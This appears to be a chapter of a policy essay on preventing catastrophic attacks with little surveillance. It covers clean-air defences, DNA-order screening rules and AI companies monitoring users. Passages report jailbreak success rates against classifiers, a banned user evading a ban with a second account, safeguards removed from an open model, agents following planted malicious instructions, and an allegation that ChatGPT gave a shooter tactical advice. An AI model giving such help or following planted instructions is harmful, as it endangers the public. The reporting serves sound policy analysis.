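The Foresight Institute has tried to combine encrypted monitoring with Drexler's old idea of an automatic defence. In its "multipolar active shields", many independent parties would each run part of a network of sensors and defensive machines. The sensors would encrypt their recordings, which nobody could read unless an agreed tripwire went off. The parties would also monitor one another, and if one used its machines illegally, the rest would act together to stop it. No single government would control the whole network, so a corrupt or frightened one could not turn all of it against the world.

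The Foresight Institute expects to need an "unprecedented level of surveillance" and doubts that homes could stay private once people can make enough weapons in a small building. The parties could see if one of them used force, but they would have much more trouble noticing a leak of private data. Encryption makes this harder, because outsiders cannot easily check a system designed to hide information.

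Deployment might also start a war. A country that installed a shield first would appear to be about to disarm its rivals, which would give them a reason to attack before the shield was ready. The Foresight Institute wants all parties to deploy at the same time but admits that it has no simple answer if they do not trust one another to wait. It also has a "great fear" that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover.

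The main precedent for privacy-preserving monitoring is discouraging. William Binney, a senior NSA official, worked on a prototype called ThinThread that would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections. Any agency able to build such protections can also leave them out, and may prefer to.

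Multipolar shields would still involve watching people. They might divide the power that comes from watching, but only if rival states agreed to deploy them together, which would be difficult because such states have rarely agreed even on counting missiles.

### Making attacks fail

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers defences that do not require surveillance. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called his programme "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralized or democratic. He argued that people tend to be freer where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland. He concluded that engineers should concentrate on inventions that protect people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous, such as secure software, vaccines and clean indoor air. His programme is differential technological development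 with the added condition that the protection should not concentrate power.

An air filter meets that condition very well. It removes viruses in the same way whether they come from an attack, a laboratory leak or a common cold. It collects no information about anyone, so a dictator who inherited it could not use it for surveillance.

Buterin returned to the subject in January 2025 and considered what to do if defence was not enough against very powerful AI. He preferred to start with rules on legal liability. If those proved too weak, he suggested giving the world a way to cut its industrial computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Chips in large data centres would stop unless several international bodies signed a weekly permit. One permit would cover all the machines, so the bodies could not use it to shut down a single rival. His programme for avoiding central control therefore includes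 an emergency switch, but using it would not involve monitoring anyone.

Defences also need funding, and Nielsen wrote that neither Bostrom nor Buterin had solved the problem of making protective technology attractive to the market. A restaurant that cleans its air pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to people its customers would otherwise have infected later. Governments neglect such spending too. The United States handed out much of its emergency stock of N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced them when Covid-19 arrived.

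### Clean air, masks and sewage

The best-developed defences of this kind are against pandemics. The costs below are rough, and they vary a good deal between countries and products.

| Defence | Approximate cost | What it helps against | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters | $100 to $300 a room, plus filters and electricity | Germs that build up in indoor air | Spread at close range, or by food, insects or sex |
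| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Several hundred dollars or more each | Germs in indoor air and on exposed surfaces | Rooms without lamps, and germs that do not spread by air |
| Reusable respirators | About $40 each | Airborne germs, wherever the wearer goes | Meals, sleep and people who refuse to wear them |
| Testing wastewater | Low for known viruses, much higher for unknown ones | Outbreaks that leave traces in sewage | Places without sewers; it only gives a warning |

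Far-ultraviolet lamps use a wavelength that kills germs but hardly penetrates living skin. In an experiment published in 2022, they reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. But a randomized trial of germicidal lamps in Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, although a further analysis suggested a modest one. Some residents may have caught infections where the lamps did not reach.

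A simple calculation shows why incomplete protection can still be worth having. Let *R* be the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If a share *a* of infections happens in places with clean air, and the cleaning prevents a share *c* of those, then *R* falls to

*R*(1 − *ac*)

Suppose *R* is 3, half of all infections happen in such places, and cleaning prevents 80% of them. *R* then falls to 1.8, so the epidemic still grows, but much more slowly. If respirators also prevent half of the remaining infections, *R* falls to 0.9, and the two measures together end an epidemic that neither would have ended alone.

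Respirators for all of the world's 8.3 billion people would cost about $330 billion at $40 each. The High-tech Panopticon would cost nearly $1.2 trillion every year at Bostrom's figure of $140 a person. Respirators last for years in storage, and governments could begin with the nurses, farmers, lorry drivers and power-station staff whose work everyone else needs to survive.

Laboratories that test wastewater can find an outbreak before doctors do. In 2022 they repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage although doctors had found no cases of paralysis, and the government offered young children in the city an extra dose of vaccine. Tests for a particular virus cannot find a new pathogen, so to find one laboratories have to sequence large amounts of genetic material from each sample and look for anything that is quickly becoming more common.

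The time gained by early detection depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every four days, an outbreak takes about 27 days to grow from one person in 10,000 to one in 100. A system that detects it at the lower level therefore gives almost four weeks' more warning than one that detects it at the higher level. That is long enough to hand out respirators from a warehouse but far too short to develop a vaccine and make billions of doses.

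Sewage from a whole city is a good natural example of structured transparency because it reveals almost nothing about any one person, but this protection depends on where the sample is taken. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage of a single dormitory, tested everyone who lived there and identified two infected students. The students benefited, but officials could use the same method to look for illegal drugs in one block of flats.

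### When the attacker keeps the advantage

Bostrom replies to all such proposals that some inventions may favour the attacker however good defences become. For example, a disease as contagious as measles might have an *R* of 15, and the filters and respirators in the calculation above would reduce it only to 4.5. To stop the epidemic, people would have to prevent more than 14 of every 15 infections. An attacker might also choose a germ that does not spread through the air. HIV had been spreading for decades when doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and air filters would not have slowed it.

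Bostrom's method for showing that halving the number of attackers would barely help also implies that defence could help more than he suggested. If a defence cut the deaths from each attack to a tenth, attackers would need ten times as many attacks to kill as many people. His range for the number of attacks needed spans four orders of magnitude, so this shifts it by one and can lower the risk by 25 percentage points. Engineers already know how to clean air, but nobody knows how to cut the number of willing attackers to a tenth, which would lower the risk by the same amount.

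That estimate assumes the defence works against whatever weapon people invent. The defence would not help against Nielsen's "dominant" recipes for ruin or Bostrom's "easy nukes". No equipment protects a crowded city from a nuclear explosion, and moving most people out of cities would be enormously expensive and take generations.

Even a good defence has to be in place before an attack, and refitting the world's schools, offices, trains and hospitals would take many years. Until then, governments would still have to catch attackers in time or keep the necessary materials and equipment away from them.

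## Monitoring laboratories, DNA orders and AI users, 2019 to 2026

While engineers build better defences, governments can try to keep dangerous materials and skills away from attackers by monitoring a few laboratories, suppliers and services. In 2019, Bostrom suggested background checks, customer checks, better tracking of equipment, licences for amateur biologists and better systems for whistleblowers. Funders could ask whether a finding would let less skilled people carry out an attack.

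By late 2026 many of these measures existed in some form, and AI developers had added another by monitoring what people ask their models.

| Subject of the monitoring | People watched | What triggers a review | Who decides | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens in American laboratories | Staff with access | Something in the FBI's background check, or a colleague's report | Federal agencies and the employer | Unregistered laboratories, and people with clean records |
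| DNA orders | Customers of companies that screen | A match with a known hazard, or a doubtful customer | The company | Companies that do not screen, and unfamiliar designs |
| New machines that make DNA | Laboratories with federal funding | A job that the screening software does not approve | The software, then the supplier | Older machines and private buyers |
| Conversations with AI models | Everyone who uses the service | Signs of violence, weapons work or hacking | The company | New accounts, and models that people run themselves |
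| The most dangerous AI functions | People and organizations that want access | A request for access | The company | Trusted insiders, and models from other developers |

### Laboratory staff

In the United States, anyone who wants to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must first pass an FBI check. Congress introduced this rule in 2002, after the anthrax letters. The FBI looks for things like a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or a past committal to a mental institution. The health or agriculture department then decides whether to grant access. In Britain, laboratories must tell the Home Office which listed pathogens they hold, and the police can demand the names of everyone with access.

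A check of official records would probably have cleared Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded that his long history of mental illness should have disqualified him, and that the Army could have learned of it from his medical records. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, now have to assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep reassessing it afterwards. They also train staff to report worrying behaviour. These measures are more likely than a records check to identify someone like Ivins. But a scientist who fears losing his job may also avoid seeing a doctor about depression, which could make him more dangerous.

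The checks are intrusive, but they cover only people who choose an unusual job at one of a few hundred registered organizations. They do not cover laboratories that never register. In December 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building contained an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, mention another illegal laboratory, which federal agents found near Las Vegas. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* criticizes officials for relying on luck to find such places. It adds that border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

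### Rules for DNA orders

When screening matches a DNA order to a known hazard, the company's staff check the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes this process from inside the industry and asks Congress to make it compulsory. He points out that screening costs money and that a company that skips it may win the orders others refuse. He is right about the incentive, though his own company screens and would gain if its rivals had to bear the same cost.

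Companies began screening DNA orders on their own initiative. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Under later guidance, summarized in ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, customers who pass worrying DNA to someone else should also check the recipient and keep a record.

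In 2024 the Biden administration decided that scientists with federal funding would have to buy DNA from companies that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due in April 2025 and a stricter one in October 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late, on November 5, 2026.

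The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organization that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check who their customers are, screen every order of at least 50 letters and keep records for eight years or more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will maintain the list of worrying sequences, verify the screening software and run mock attacks to test it.

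The providers of this software must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Until now, a company could resolve a false alarm by calling the customer. Under the new policy, the FBI may also receive reports about harmless scientists, whose privacy will depend on how long the FBI keeps the reports and what else it uses them for.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Penalty |
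|---|---|---|
| United States, with federal funding | Mandatory, with full force from October 2027 | Loss of funding, and up to five years without any more |
| United States, without federal funding | Voluntary | None |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | None |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue |

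The second row shows a serious gap, because an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and a private attacker would not need any. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover everyone. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make all providers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Bills not passed by January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress, and NTI hopes the next Congress will pass a combined version early in its term.

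*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes several American biologists on the November policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules do not cover machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back, but the policy doesn't require it. She also noted that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

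### Do companies catch hazardous orders?

In 2006 a British newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not properly checked the buyer. In a much larger test in 2023, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed orders with 38 companies for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 supplied it. The testers knew the weaknesses of screening better than most attackers would, and they never assembled a virus. Even so, the result shows that voluntary screening could not reliably stop a skilled buyer.

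In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and others published a study of the software that screens DNA orders, which the Hindustan Times summarizes in *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers used AI to redesign the proteins of known hazards and found that the software sometimes missed the redesigned versions. They worked only on computers and did not show that these proteins would be dangerous. The software's makers issued corrections before the study appeared, after which the programs detected on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The software will need further corrections whenever the design tools improve.

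Many companies may not be using any such software. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and the largest companies generally do screen. For example, Mehta and Hopkins report that BGI, one of the biggest providers in China, has told an industry consortium that it follows the consortium's standards, although China has no national policy on screening. They also estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies that want their business have a reason to follow American rules.

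Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics, wants more than 80% of companies to screen DNA orders and 90% of providers to recognize hazards in realistic tests by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, a company chosen at random would have a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of catching a hazardous order. That is far short of the 999 in every 1,000 attempts that the authorities would have to stop in the earlier example of ten million capable people. But DNA screening does not have to reach that rate alone, because an attacker with the right DNA still has to do a great deal of difficult laboratory work.

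Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from knowing which companies might let an order through. That uncertainty should discourage attackers, since a wrong guess could bring the police. But it requires keeping individual companies' failures secret, so customers and journalists cannot put pressure on the worst ones. The public would have to trust NIST, or whoever runs the tests, to do that instead.

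### Watching what people ask an AI model

An AI company can monitor its users with software called a classifier, which scores questions and answers for signs of activity such as weapons work or hacking. The classifier can block an answer immediately. It can also refer the account to human reviewers, who may warn the user, close the account or tell the police.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested one such system on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get round the safeguards of its model Claude. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but they also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or 3,800 in every million. That error rate is tolerable when the only harm is an unanswered question, but a company could not report 3,800 people to the police for every million messages, so it has to set a much higher threshold for reports than for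 refusals.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The company banned the account but did not report it. On February 10, 2026, the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide.

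OpenAI said afterwards that it reported users only when it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account had not met this test. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) also says that OpenAI does not report more people because an unexpected police visit can be distressing and reports raise concerns about privacy.

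The attacker evaded the ban by using a second ChatGPT account. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered this account only after the police had published the attacker's name. The company promised to get better at catching banned users who return, to strengthen its rules on contacting the police and to set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement.

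The dispute grew in September, when the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources. According to CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine alleged that the chatbot had given tactical advice. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the article. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. The province, survivors and witnesses were already suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered a further media report in November.

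OpenAI did not call the police, though its software had flagged the attacker eight months before the massacre and trained staff had been alarmed. The police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns. A report would have given them more evidence about somebody they knew, but nobody can say whether they would have acted on it. Outsiders also cannot judge OpenAI's threshold for reporting users without knowing how many people wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If reviewers wrongly thought one in 100,000 of them dangerous and reported them all, the police would have 8,000 harmless people to visit.

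OpenAI's requirement that the danger be "imminent" is harder to defend. It suits a threat to shoot someone tonight, but a careful attacker may prepare for months, and someone trying to make a biological weapon almost certainly would. For threats as grave as a biological weapon, a credible sign of intent should be enough for a report, even if the attack is far off. Fewer people would give such a sign than write about violence, so the lower threshold need not produce many more reports.

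A company that bans a dangerous user without telling anyone may no longer be able to monitor him. He can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or go to a competitor that doesn't know about the ban. If companies shared lists of banned users, bans would be more effective, but one reviewer's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major AI service, with no court to hear an appeal.

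### Dangerous functions for approved users

An AI model's answers about hacking are especially hard to classify as safe or unsafe. A programmer who asks for help finding a flaw in a bank's software may want to fix it or to rob the bank, and the same answer would help with either. AI companies have therefore begun to decide whether to answer based on who is asking.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the full version to a small group of testers and plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak, so that people who protect computer systems can find weaknesses before attackers do.

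OpenAI's approach is much like the rule for laboratory staff. The company checks a small number of people closely and can leave a dangerous function out of everyone else's version. Both share a weakness, which is that a trusted person may turn out to be the attacker. OpenAI's approach is worse in one respect, because the company decides for itself whom to trust, whereas a scientist who fails an FBI check can appeal to a government department. Large companies will qualify more easily than an independent researcher or a small hospital, although the hospital may need the help more.

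### Models that anyone can run

None of this monitoring covers models that people run on their own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable equipment can then use or alter the model without the developer's knowledge. In May 2026 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that these open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap were the same for cyber skills, and a developer published the weights of such a model, people could download a model comparable to Astra by about January 2027. Epoch's figure describes general ability, so the delay for a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter.

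In four months, software companies can repair many of the flaws that approved users find, but not every hospital or water company can install the repairs in that time. Preparing for a new biological weapon would take far longer than four months.

One argument for publishing models is that outsiders can examine them. In September 2025 an American government centre published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run on its own machines. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek could not have prevented these tests, whereas anyone studying a closed model through its developer's service needs the developer's permission. Open models also let a doctor or lawyer use AI without sending confidential records to another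 company.

An even stronger argument for publishing a model's weights is that it is the surest way to keep a small group from having sole access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues feared that such access could enable a coup. But publishing the weights also means that no supplier can object to how a government uses the model. Anthropic could refuse to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but the developer of an open model would probably never learn that it was being used that way.

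The main argument for restriction is that nobody can recall a published model. Its safeguards are also easy to remove. In 2023 researchers removed most of them from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Specialized models for biology often have no safeguards. EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), a press release from Australian campaigners, cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any. Many of those tools may be harmless, so the figure is weak evidence of how many need safeguards.

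How much harm a new open model adds depends on what people can already get. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. This version performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released, and in biology it was only slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI was testing its own product, but its finding fits the laboratory trial in which AI models of that period did not clearly help novices. Neither result is much evidence about the models of late 2026.

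Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on hazardous biology. This hardly harmed the model's other abilities, and 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the subject failed to do so. The model could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, so the protection is incomplete. However, users cannot simply switch it off as they can an ordinary safeguard.

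On this evidence, publishing most models seems better than restricting them, because it has added little danger and does protect against concentrated power. Restriction seems better when tests show that a model could help a small group cause a catastrophe, since publication can't be undone. But restrictions would be hard to enforce. Several of the leading open models come from China, so an American rule against publishing would mostly delay American models.

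### When the equipment becomes common

An AI model cannot by itself supply a pathogen, so the spread of open models makes controlling materials more important. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signers of an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes their warning that AI may "meaningfully erode" the lack of knowledge that has held attackers back. The signatories have an interest in a remedy that puts the work on another industry, but screening would help prevent attacks whichever model the attacker used.

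This kind of targeted monitoring nearly avoids the dilemma. A DNA company checks one product that few people buy, and SecureDNA's cryptography lets it do so without revealing the customer's design. Nobody has to read private messages or watch a home. However, this works only while inspectors can find where the DNA is made, and laboratories can already buy benchtop machines that make it. Bostrom wanted to limit synthesis to a few providers. The American policy of November 2026 instead lets laboratories own machines, but new ones must not run a job unless approved screening software has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline work.

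If such machines became as common as printers, there would be far more checks, but people need not lose much privacy. Many colour copiers detect a pattern on banknotes and block copying, and hardly anyone feels watched. A DNA machine could check for hazards in a similar way. But many colour laser printers also add tiny yellow dots to each page that encode the printer's serial number, which can help investigators trace a leaked document. Once every machine has a built-in check, manufacturers can add other functions that most owners never notice.

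Hundreds of millions of people already use AI services for letters, homework and worries about their health, so scanning every conversation for signs of danger is much closer to mass surveillance than to inspecting uranium mines. Companies could limit the intrusion by searching only for requests for help with weapons and serious attacks, but after Tumbler Ridge they came under public pressure to report more people for more reasons.

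The monitoring also covers only people who use equipment with the checks built in. A government that wanted to stop people from running open models would have to control the sale of powerful chips or search private computers, as Joy's inspectors of "cyberspace" might have done. It can avoid these measures as long as an attacker needs DNA from a supplier or machine that screens. If people learn to build good DNA synthesizers from ordinary parts, the authorities will have no supplier to inspect and will have to look for the machines in people's homes.
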